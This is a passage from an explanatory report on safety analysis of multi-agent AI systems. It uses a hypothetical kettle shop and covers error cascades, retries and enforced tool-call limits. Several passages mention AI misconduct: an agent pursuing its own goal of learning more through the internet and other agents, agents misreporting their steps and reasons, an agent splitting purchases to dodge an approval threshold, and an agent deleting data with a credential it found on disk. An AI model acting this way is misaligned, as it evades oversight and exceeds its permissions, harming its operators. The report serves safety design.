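Reid and colleagues concentrate on unreliable agents and say less about deceptive ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) helps fill this gap by adding a column to the STPA table for the AI characteristic behind each cause. One of its examples is an agent that has developed a separate goal of learning more and uses the internet and agents in other systems to pursue it. The shop's decision scenarios should include an agent that understands its instructions but pursues a different goal.

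### When the model's reasoning is hidden

Thomas says that identifying a controller's wrong belief is usually not enough, because the team can't prevent the belief without knowing how it could arise. This is difficult with a language model, which Reid and colleagues advise treating as a black box "lacking a theory of assured control". Asking the agent to explain itself may not help, since an agent that misreports which steps it completed could also misreport its reasons. A critic could fairly object that "the model decided wrongly" is not an explanation, because it fits every possible mistake.

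Bellay and colleagues reply by drawing on how organisations handle human error. Under what they call the person approach, an organisation blames the individual and responds with training or discipline. Under the system approach, it accepts that people will make mistakes and changes their surroundings to prevent or limit the harm. For example, engineers can design a cockpit that makes a pilot's mistakes less dangerous even though nobody can fully inspect the pilot's reasoning.

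For the shop, this could mean software outside the model that refuses any order bringing the kettles on the shelves and on order above 800, about 20 days' sales. On Wednesday, the software would have counted

12 + 450 + 400 = 862

and refused the order. It would not matter whether the agent had misread a list, lost an instruction or obeyed a hidden message.

But the limit would have failed on Tuesday. There were 412 kettles on the shelves, so the order for 450 also brought the true total to 862. The software would have read the same faulty count of 12 as the agent, calculated 12 + 450 = 462 and let the order through. A constraint can block an unsafe action whatever the model's reasons for it, but only if the constraint uses correct information, so the shop still needs the feedback scenarios.

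The reply has other limits. Software can reject a bad order, but it can't place a necessary order that the agent has missed. To catch a missing order, the shop would need something like an alert when stock is low and nobody has ordered. Some conditions are also hard for software to check, such as whether a customer's kettle really arrived broken.

An agent may also find a way around a limit. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a finance agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so an inventory agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Splitting orders would not get around the shop's limit, because that limit applies to the total.

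The objection is partly right, because a decision scenario explains less for a language model than for ordinary code, where an analyst can often find the faulty rule. The team can still learn which inputs matter by repeating a decision many times and changing one input, such as the position of the rule about open orders. The feedback, control path and process scenarios explain almost as much as they would for ordinary code, because they mostly concern things outside the model.

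### When to stop

Analysts can trace every cause back to an earlier one. Monday's update may have failed because a scanner lost its connection, which may have happened because the owner never replaced the warehouse's old router. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, recommends starting with broad scenarios, looking for solutions, and adding detail only where the team has not found one. A decision scenario is also limited to the controller itself. Once the analyst knows which input would produce the unsafe action, the source of that input belongs in a feedback scenario.

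For agents, the team can reasonably stop looking for deeper causes when it can name a constraint that works whatever the deeper cause, something other than the agent to enforce it, and information for enforcing it that the same fault would not corrupt. For the failed update, the shop could have software read each stock figure back after a delivery and alert the warehouse if it has not changed. This works whether the fault is in the scanner, the router or the inventory service, so the analyst does not need to investigate the router further. Telling the stock agent to check open orders does not meet the conditions, because the agent may lose the instruction. The limit of 800 kettles meets them for Wednesday's order but not for Tuesday's, so the analyst has to keep investigating the stock count.

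The team also stops searching for causes at the system's boundary. The shop cannot change how a supplier's automatic top-up works, but it can switch the feature off in its own account or refuse deliveries it did not order. If the team finds no workable constraint for a scenario, it should record the scenario as an open risk and have the owner decide whether to accept it or remove the agent's ability to take the action.

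To check coverage, the analyst can go through all four classes for each unsafe control action. The 11 actions in the shop's table give 44 combinations, and each needs at least one scenario or a written reason why there is none. Many will need more, since Carlucci and colleagues averaged roughly 11 scenarios per unsafe control action. One entry per combination shows that the analyst considered every part of the loop, but other causes may still be missing. Before closing a class, the analyst should ask the warehouse staff and whoever writes the agents' instructions to try to add another scenario.

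## Estimating how fast and how far an error spreads

A loss scenario describes how one agent's mistake could reach another, but not how many wrong actions would follow or how long anyone would have to stop them. The shop needs rough estimates of both to decide which scenarios to deal with first. A fault that refunds every customer within minutes is more urgent than a bad supplier order that the shop has two weeks to cancel. STPA does not produce these estimates, so the analyst needs other sources, starting with an older argument about why small failures spread in some systems.

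### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), an encyclopedia entry, he traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators made things worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

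Perrow starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and its operators. Engineers add alarms and backups, but occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated and defeat these protections. Whether this becomes a serious accident depends on two properties of the system:

- Interactions are complex when parts share connections, feed back into one another or can only be observed indirectly. They are linear when a failure affects only the next steps in a familiar sequence.
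- Coupling is tight when steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, only one method works and there is little slack. It is loose when people can delay, reorder or substitute.

Complex interactions produce unexpected failures, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its failure may be impossible to stop but is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that such a system will eventually have an accident however hard people try to prevent it. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. If such an accident could kill hundreds of people, he wants society to abandon the system, scale it back or redesign it completely.

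Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. He attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. The shop's incident on Tuesday would also fall outside the theory, because it began with a single failed update that a simple check could have caught.

### Leveson, the high-reliability researchers and Perrow's reply

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that complexity and coupling make a design riskier, but object to the idea that accidents are inevitable in particular industries. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to normal accidents, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash.

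This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Perrow also expects such accidents to be rare. He cites a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling directly and supported his theory. But he acknowledges that he may have judged how tightly coupled some industries were by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The shop can likewise choose to send refunds immediately or hold them for an hour to leave time for corrections.

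Another group of critics, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. These high-reliability researchers credited habits such as paying close attention to small failures, duplicating checks and letting people on the front line make decisions. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

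Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits transfer easily. Aborting a landing at sea is safe because there is usually little other traffic, but a pilot who does it at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway. The organisations in these studies also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. A company that runs agents on a supplier's language model lacks that understanding, and the supplier regularly updates the model.

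Perrow responds to calls for more safeguards by arguing that they can add complexity. His book *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the US nuclear defence system, went further, arguing that backups may do more harm than good. Leveson and colleagues partly agree. Challenger's managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers have other options, such as removing a hazard or separating parts, which can make a system simpler.

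The shop can therefore judge each safeguard by whether it adds or removes connections. A third checking agent would add connections, because it would also read the stock count and send messages that the other agents might misread. Moving the payments key out of the operations agent's reach would only remove one. Leveson's position is more useful to a team that can still change its design, but Perrow gives a good reason not to assume that the team has found every interaction.

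### Four questions about coupling

Perrow became less pessimistic about large networks after many computer systems mishandled the date change in 2000. The failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. A plant might be tightly coupled internally but only loosely connected to other systems. Agents can tighten some of those connections, because they carry information from one company's service to another's in seconds, without anyone reviewing it.

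Perrow's two properties suggest four questions for each action an agent can take:

| Question | Supplier order | Refund | Server cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there time to intervene? | Up to two weeks | Seconds | From noon until the evening |
| Can the shop reverse it? | Yes, while the supplier will still cancel | Only if the customer orders again | Yes, within minutes |
| Is there a buffer or a substitute? | Cash to pay for the extra stock | None once the money has gone | None, because the agent books only what it expects to need |
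| Is there a hidden dependency? | The stock count, which refunds also rely on | The stock count, which orders also rely on | Net sales, which refunds reduce |

The first three questions are about coupling, and the fourth is about complexity. Based on the answers, refunds are the most tightly coupled of the three actions, although the supplier order involved more goods.

The useful time to intervene is the time available minus the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. On Tuesday, the person on call had several hours to restore the servers, but none of that time was useful because no alert arrived.

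The third question shows how agents can make a system more tightly coupled even when the shop keeps its old rules. Perrow observes that people in loosely coupled systems often find substitutes nobody planned, whereas designers of tightly coupled systems have to build them in. The stock agent can use only the tools the shop has given it, so the shop has to think of every substitute in advance.

Perrow also describes a dilemma over who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central control, because someone who can see the whole system has to act fast, but complex interactions require local control, because the people closest to the work are best placed to understand a surprise. In the shop, the warehouse staff can see 412 kettles on the shelves but have no way to stop a refund, while the person on call, who can stop every agent, can't see the shelves.

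### Ninety orders before the first correction

The time question is easy to turn into a number. Suppose the shop grows until its stock agent places two orders a minute, and the first sign of a mistake arrives 45 minutes after the first wrong order. By then the agent has placed

2 × 45 = 90 orders.

This estimate assumes that the agent works at a steady rate, that every order is wrong and that someone stops it the moment the sign arrives. If only one order in ten is wrong, about nine of the 90 are bad, but someone still has to find them. If the person on call needs another 15 minutes to understand the problem, the total rises to 120 orders. Cleaning up can take much longer than the mistake itself. At five minutes per cancellation, 90 orders would take one person seven and a half hours.

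The shop can also work backwards from the damage it can accept. To allow no more than five wrong orders during a 45-minute delay, it would have to limit the agent to one order every nine minutes or get feedback sooner.

How soon feedback arrives depends partly on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that errors show up quickly in software engineering because programs can check the output. In long-term planning, nothing shows whether a plan was the best one, and early errors compound over every later step. Ordering from suppliers is more like long-term planning, because the shop may not learn that it bought too many kettles until they fail to sell.

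### Retries that multiply

Retries are a common safeguard, but they also add load. When a request fails, software usually sends it again, which gets around most brief faults. Retries cause problems when several layers of software retry without coordinating.

Suppose the support agent uses a refund tool, the tool calls the shop's payment program, and the program contacts the payments service. The agent, the tool and the program each try up to four times. If the payments service is down, the program sends four requests each time the tool calls it, the tool calls it four times for each attempt by the agent, and the agent makes four attempts. One refund can therefore become

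4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

This is the worst case, in which every request fails and no layer tells the one above it to stop trying. If each request instead fails independently with probability q, the layers together simply keep trying until one request succeeds or they reach 64. The expected number of requests is then

(1 − q⁶⁴) / (1 − q).

| Chance that a request fails | Expected requests per refund |
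|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | 64 |

The extra load is negligible on an ordinary day and greatest when the service is already failing, so a test in normal conditions would show very little of it. An agent may also have no fixed limit of four, because the language model decides whether to try again and may look for another way to complete the task.

If the requests succeed but every confirmation gets lost, one customer could receive up to 64 refunds unless the payments service recognises repeated requests.

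### Failures that outlast their cause

Extra requests can keep a service down after the original fault is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure and describes such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and whose clients normally send 30. Software resends any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even when clients return to sending 30, because the server spends much of its capacity on repeats of requests it has already served.

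If B requests are overdue, the repeats add about B/4 requests per step, for a total of about 30 + B/4. This total exceeds the server's capacity of 35 once B is greater than 20, and the backlog then creates enough work to sustain itself.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and one outage lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade fit the pattern. In over half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. These figures can't show how common metastable failures are, because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, and the researchers often had to judge from incomplete accounts. *Analyzing Metastable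 Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud company, reports that existing protections prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures and that metastable ones are rare.

Huang and colleagues also explain why companies knowingly run systems that can fail this way. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. This saves a lot of money, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

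Self-sustaining failures do not always involve overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a gaming platform where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. They trace metastable failures to loops in which each part adjusts to stabilise itself and so destabilises another. The shop has a similar loop between its server cuts and its net sales. Correcting the stock count on Wednesday would stop the unnecessary refunds but might not bring the servers back. The analyst should therefore check, for every loop in the control structure, whether fixing the original cause would stop the harm.

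This research partly supports both Perrow and Leveson. The failures come from interactions that engineers rarely foresee, as Perrow would expect. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the program that managed the platform's servers and proved that the new version would recover from a defined set of shocks. The proof covers only those shocks, but they did not need to know the particular fault in advance.

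### When each error causes more than one new error

The number of agents that read each output affects how far an error spreads. Suppose one wrong output reaches three agents, and each accepts it with probability 0.5 and produces a wrong output of its own. On average, each error then causes

3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new errors.

If each of those new errors also reaches three agents, the expected number of new errors is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 at the second step, about 3.4 at the third and about 5.1 at the fourth. After ten steps, the expected total is about 171 errors, including the original.

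Now add a check that stops 60% of wrong outputs before another agent acts on them. Each error causes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 new errors, and the expected total, however long the process runs, is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

The total stays finite only when each error causes fewer than one new error on average. Here, a check achieves that if it stops more than a third of the errors:

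| Share of errors the check stops | New errors per error | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | Grows without limit |
| 20% | 1.2 | Grows without limit |
| 40% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Raising the share of errors that the check catches from 40% to 60% prevents 7.5 errors on average, while raising it from 60% to 80% prevents only about one more. An imperfect check can be very valuable if it brings the system well below the threshold.

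These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely. Even without a check, about 24% of cascades would die out because, at some step, no agent accepted the error. With the 60% check, about 65% of the original errors would cause no further errors, but a few would cause many more than 2.5.

The calculation also assumes that there is always another agent to mislead, that all agents are equally likely to accept an error and that each decision is independent. The shop has only four agents, so growth would soon level off unless they kept repeating the error to one another. Independence matters most for the check. If the check always catches arithmetic mistakes and always misses stale data, it may stop 60% of errors overall, but a stale count will pass every time and spread by a factor of 1.5 at each step, as it would without the check. Checks that share a model with the agents are especially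 likely to have such blind spots.

### What planted errors did in experiments

Several experiments from 2026 help replace the invented acceptance rate of 0.5 with measured values. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the first agent in a group, then counted how many agents relied on it. They tested six software frameworks with three network shapes: chains, in which each agent passes work to the next; stars, in which a central agent directs the others; and meshes, in which every agent can read what the others write.

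In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, even in some groups that had a reviewer. It moved step by step along chains, spread to all the workers in a star once the central agent accepted it, and reached nearly every agent in a mesh within three steps.

The starting point made a large difference in the two star-shaped frameworks:

| Framework | Spread from the central agent | Spread from a worker |
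|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The shop's four agents form a star around the coordinator. The stock agent is one of the workers, so the coordinator could have stopped its report of a shortage but passed it on instead. An error in the coordinator's own instructions, such as a wrong refund rule, would go directly to the workers, with no agent in between to stop it.

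Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the spread. They estimated that the chance of an error passing along one connection in one round ranged from 0.37 in a mesh to 0.92 in a chain, so an acceptance rate of 0.5 is plausible for an error like this one. Agents rarely corrected themselves after accepting the error, with at most a 0.025 chance of dropping it per round.

But the error spread more easily than most because it was part of an agent's instructions. When the researchers sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final product. The main exception was one chain framework working on multi-step mathematics, where it corrupted 46.7% of results. An analyst should therefore assume a higher acceptance rate for errors in instructions and standing rules than for an unsupported remark by another agent.

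*Hallucination Cascade*, by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), seems to show the opposite, despite its title. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents writing on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw all the earlier answers and wrote a new one. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

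Some of this improvement probably came from the choice of models. Llama-3-70B's average score across all its answers matched the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains, which suggests that Llama always went last. Llama also made the fewest unsupported claims. When the researchers put GPT-5.3 last in separate runs, the final score was between 0.326 and 0.338, still better than the 0.418 it averaged in the main experiment. Later agents therefore did seem to correct some errors, but fewer than the main result suggests.

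The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Of the changes they recorded, 35.2% were corrections, and about half left the problem in place, whether unchanged, weaker, worse or transformed. If half of all errors survive each handoff, the number of errors falls along a chain, where each output has one main reader. With three readers per output, the same survival rate multiplies errors by 1.5 at each handoff, as in the earlier calculation. Results from a chain can therefore understate the risk in a more connected system.

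### Handoffs in ordinary language

The remaining changes in Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment included claims that disappeared (11.4%) and correct claims that later agents distorted or removed (3.8%). Agents risk such losses when they pass work along in ordinary language. A conventional program sends a stock count in named fields, and the receiving program can reject a message that has no time or unit. An agent might instead write, "We're short of kettles, and more will arrive in two weeks," which omits where the count came from, when the agent read it and whether anyone looked at the shelves.

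Without those details, the next agent can't tell whether it has received two independent reports or the same report twice. The support agent had this problem on Tuesday.

Rewording also makes errors harder to trace. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having accepted a false claim if its conclusion depends on the claim, even if the agent never repeats it. The support agent's apology to a customer might not mention a stock count, so someone searching the logs for "12 kettles" would miss it. The analyst should therefore treat every free-text handoff as a place where an error can spread without leaving an obvious trace in the logs.

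### Predicting spread from single agents

REPA, the model behind the predictions of Yu and colleagues described earlier, estimates spread without observing every possible cascade. For each agent, it measures how much a change in the incoming material alters the agent's input, and how much the altered input changes its output. It then multiplies these effects along each path and adds the results.

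Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose the stock agent passes on 0.8 of an error in the stock count, the coordinator passes on 0.9 of what it receives, and the support agent acts on 0.5. The effect through all three is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

The support agent also reads the count directly, which adds 0.5 and brings the total to 0.86. This direct reading more than doubles the effect of the faulty count, even though it looks like a safeguard.

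REPA's rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression, is an average over three Qwen language models, each tested with six ways of organising agents. Direct regression predicts the final effect from the original error without tracing the error through the agents. REPA was good at ranking situations from least to most susceptible, but only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the effect, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A language model scored the differences between outputs, and Yu and colleagues state that their later check of this scoring does not validate the measurements behind the predictions.

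Their simpler finding, that an error does more damage when it enters through a shared input, may be more useful to the shop. When the same error reached every agent that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about two to four points when it reached only one agent. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when an error reached the shared input. A faulty inventory record is this kind of shared error, so the hidden-dependency question deserves more attention than the reliability of any one agent.

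### From answering questions to changing services

The experiments mostly involved answering questions, solving problems and analysing data, and Xie and colleagues leave longer tasks that use tools to future research. The shop's agents differ from those in the experiments in several ways that affect the estimates.

An agent can use what it learned in training to correct another agent's mistake about photosynthesis, but it didn't learn how many kettles are in the shop's warehouse. A later agent therefore has nothing to compare with the faulty count. Even general topics varied considerably in the experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, who found the fewest unsupported claims on photosynthesis and DNA and the most on black holes and the Roman Empire. For facts about one company's stock or customers, the analyst should expect less correction than in these experiments.

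A wrong answer also stays in the conversation, while a refund changes a record that other agents read. A network drawn only from messages, like the one Xie and colleagues use, would leave out links such as the one through net sales, so the analyst has to add the shared services before applying the Xie model or REPA.

The experiments also measured spread in steps or rounds, not minutes, so they can't show whether a person would have had time to intervene. They scored answers without considering how hard wrong ones would be to undo. But real services block some errors that a conversation would let through. For example, a payments service may refuse to refund more than the customer paid, and a supplier may question an unusually large order. The measured rates could therefore be too low or too high for the shop.

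They still help show which conclusions depend on the exact rate. With three readers per output, the range of 0.37 to 0.92 from Xie and colleagues gives between 1.1 and 2.8 new errors per error. Errors grow across that whole range, so the shop needs some kind of check. To prevent growth, the check would have to stop just over 10% of errors at the low end and about 64% at the high end. The 60% check that held the expected total to 2.5 would not contain the spread at the high end, so the shop should measure how often its own agents accept a wrong stock count before relying on that check.

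## Turning the findings into enforced limits and tests

To enforce a constraint such as "the stock agent must not order when goods on the shelves and on order already cover expected sales", developers must specify which records the program compares, when it compares them and what it does if the comparison fails. Adding the constraint to the agent's instructions leaves these details unspecified.

### From a loss to a rule that software can check

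Doshi and colleagues work through the problem with a hypothetical calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has tools to list events, change events and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals details of the appointment, even though every tool works properly and nobody attacks the system.

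The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. To prevent it, emails about an event may include only its essential details unless the user authorises more. The other people at a meeting value timely news, so another loss is late notice of a change. The agent must therefore promptly tell everyone attending when it changes an event.

Software would struggle to enforce either requirement as worded, because it would have to judge what is private and what is prompt. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them as two specifications:

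- **Data flow:** Event details are private to the people attending that event. Anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient has no right to see.
- **Order of calls:** An email to each person attending must directly follow every change to an event.

The colleagues were not attending the medical appointment, so the first specification blocks the email even if the model does not recognise the appointment as sensitive. The second replaces "promptly" with "next", which a program can check from a list of calls.

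The shop's constraint on supplier orders can be split the same way. A data-flow rule might stop the agent from basing an order on a stock count older than the last delivery. A rule on the sequence of calls might require the agent to read the list of open orders before it places a new one.

### Block, require, allow or confirm

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers, which software outside the agent should enforce by checking each tool call before it runs. The shop examples are invented:

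| Tier | Calendar agent | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details in an email to someone not attending | A supplier order based on a count older than the last delivery |
| Require | An email to each person attending after a change | A smaller supplier order after a refund for goods it included |
| Allow | The first notice to each person after a change | A refund for an order the customer cancelled before dispatch |
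| Confirm | An email that includes private information | An unusually large supplier order |

Blocking an action is the simplest limit to enforce, since the software only has to refuse a call. If an action is required, the software has to take it or keep the task open until the agent does.

Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent probably has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this policy would also block the notices that the second specification requires.

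### Labels, and what the Alloy check established

The data-flow rule works only if the software can identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool's provider would have to state what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A label could be "unsure", which might trigger a confirmation request.

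MCP already has four optional hints, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it deals with the outside world. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these hints enforce nothing, since a provider can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026. *APPA* (2026) offers a way to handle tools with incomplete labels. It is designed so that a check that passes with partial labels would also pass with full ones.

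Labels would not have helped with Tuesday's count of 12 kettles. The count came from the shop's own inventory service, so its label would probably have been "verified". To block the order, the software would have needed another source, such as the courier, for the time of the last delivery.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules by describing the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

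The check showed that the rules block every leak in sequences up to that length and still let the agent do its job. It used no language model or working calendar, assumed the labels were correct, and could not rule out leaks in longer sequences. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real calls.

### Rules enforced on working agents

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents such software, with rules for airline bookings, online retail and general computer tasks. One rule requires a refund amount to come from a booking the agent has looked up. The software checks the agent's plan before the agent starts, checks each call before it runs, and checks at the end for required actions that are still outstanding.

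Four language models broke none of the rules in 207 tasks. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% without a violation, compared with 46.5% under the best alternative, at a little under twice the cost. Writing the rules took a few hours for each area.

The software blocks any call that would break a written rule, so the lack of violations is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results. Following a rule does not always prevent harm. For example, the shop's support agent did check the stock before it refunded 50 customers.

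A shell is harder to control because a single command can do many things. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, monitors what it reads, writes and sends, and keeps the changes only if they follow the rules. Labels follow the data, so the software allows an agent to upload a harmless report but refuses the same command after the agent copies a confidential file into the report.

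Tether stopped every attack within its scope on two sets of coding tasks, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. Its scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule. Tether also can't track data in detail through a database, though it can block access to one.

### From hazards to new controllers

Controls can go beyond rules about individual calls. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use STPA to invent controllers for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and has almost none. With a language model's help, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and considered 10 to 15 possible designs for each.

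A controller can have any of four aims. Here they are applied to the hazard that the shop owes suppliers for more goods than it can expect to sell:

| Aim | Possible control |
|---|---|
| Prevent the hazard | Refuse orders that take the total above a limit |
| Make the hazard less likely | Read each stock figure back after a delivery |
| Make a loss less likely once the hazard exists | Ask the supplier to cancel |
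| Make the loss smaller | Agree on a right to return unsold goods |

Hong and colleagues chose three hazards, drew a control structure with the new controllers, and repeated the last two steps of STPA on one of its control actions. They found that their monitoring plan included a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would look at it or keep responding after many false alarms. They then added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alerts, and a named person to check in with the operator every month. This was a worked example in a position paper, so it doesn't show whether the controls would work in use.

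### Supervisors that act while the system runs

Some dangers become apparent only during operation, so a controller may need to adapt its response as conditions change. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a supervisor for warehouse robots at Amazon Robotics. The original design could only continue normally or make an emergency stop. STPA identified nine unsafe control actions, including a late stop and a failure to slow down near a person.

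The supervisor is between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and delays. A predictor estimates what will happen next, and a decision engine can change the robot's mode, slow it or stop it. One requirement is that the robot slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within two seconds of a detected problem. The proposed test injects faults and passes only if the robot slows every time.

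Negri's slides state that the design meets all eight safety requirements, but they describe the work as "development in progress". In March 2026, Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a longer trial with 120.

The shop could borrow the idea of a graduated response. If refunds rose unusually fast, a supervisor could slow them before stopping them. This would be less disruptive than shutting down the support agent, which also answers customers' mail.

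*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes software for detecting a cascade among agents. The software estimates how strongly each agent's activity affects the others through messages, memory, tools and execution. It raises an alarm when this influence grows and becomes more tightly linked, and it identifies the agent where the trouble probably began. It is designed mainly to detect attacks, and it needs a map of which agents can affect which. The shop would have to include the link through net sales in that map. Some wrong actions may take effect before the alarm, so detection works best alongside measures that leave time to respond.

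### Measures that loosen coupling

| Measure | What it provides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an action before it takes effect | Time to cancel | A delay to every correct action |
| Use reversible operations | A way to repair mistakes | Storage and more complex software |
| Cap spending and rates | A limit on the damage | Delays on unusually busy days |
| Add a circuit breaker, which stops calls after repeated failures | An end to runaway retries | Lost service and half-finished tasks |
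| Narrow each credential | Fewer ways to do harm | More setup for each new task |
| Keep backups outside the agent's reach | Recovery after a deletion | Storage, practice restores and the loss of recent changes |
| Send separate feedback to a person | Earlier detection | Staff time and false alarms |

A hold has to cover every route to an action. An agent deleted data at PocketOS by calling the hosting company, Railway, directly with a long-lived credential it had found on disk. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that deletions made through the dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but deletions made through direct calls were immediate. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both. A narrower credential could have prevented the deletion.

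An "undo" command may not restore everything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the last condition because the customer may already have acted on it, for example by buying a kettle elsewhere.

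Restoring a backup can cause harm too. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a whole file erased edits that someone had made after the agent's change. A merge kept later edits in separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. Similarly, restoring Monday's inventory on Wednesday would erase the record of Tuesday's sales. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could undo effects outside the agent's own system.

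A circuit breaker stops retries, but the shop must still find out which refunds went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied this problem by interrupting tool calls in a test system. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, a simple version of the system repeated 117 actions, while a version with full safeguards repeated none. When Xu turned off the step that checks the outside service for the result, the system still avoided duplicates, but in all 100 crashes just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. The full safeguards cut throughput to about one-seventh, which might be acceptable for refunds but not for routine stock checks.

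### A hold, a cap and a question for the shop

In the earlier calculation, the stock agent placed 90 orders, at two a minute, before the first sign of a mistake arrived at minute 45. If the shop held every order for 60 minutes, during which it could cancel, all 90 would still be waiting at that point. If the person on call then took 15 minutes to understand the problem and cancelled the whole queue, none would reach a supplier.

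If the sign takes D minutes, the response takes R and the hold lasts H, the number of orders that escape is

2 × (D + R − H), or zero if the result is negative.

With D = 45 and R = 15, 120 orders escape with no hold, 60 with a 30-minute hold and none with a 60-minute hold. The 60-minute hold leaves no margin, so two orders escape for each extra minute of delay.

The calculation depends on the person being able to cancel the whole queue at once. Suppose they stop the agent at minute 45 but have to cancel orders one at a time, which takes five minutes each. The last order leaves at minute 105, so the person has time to cancel only 60 / 5 = 12 orders, and the other 78 go out.

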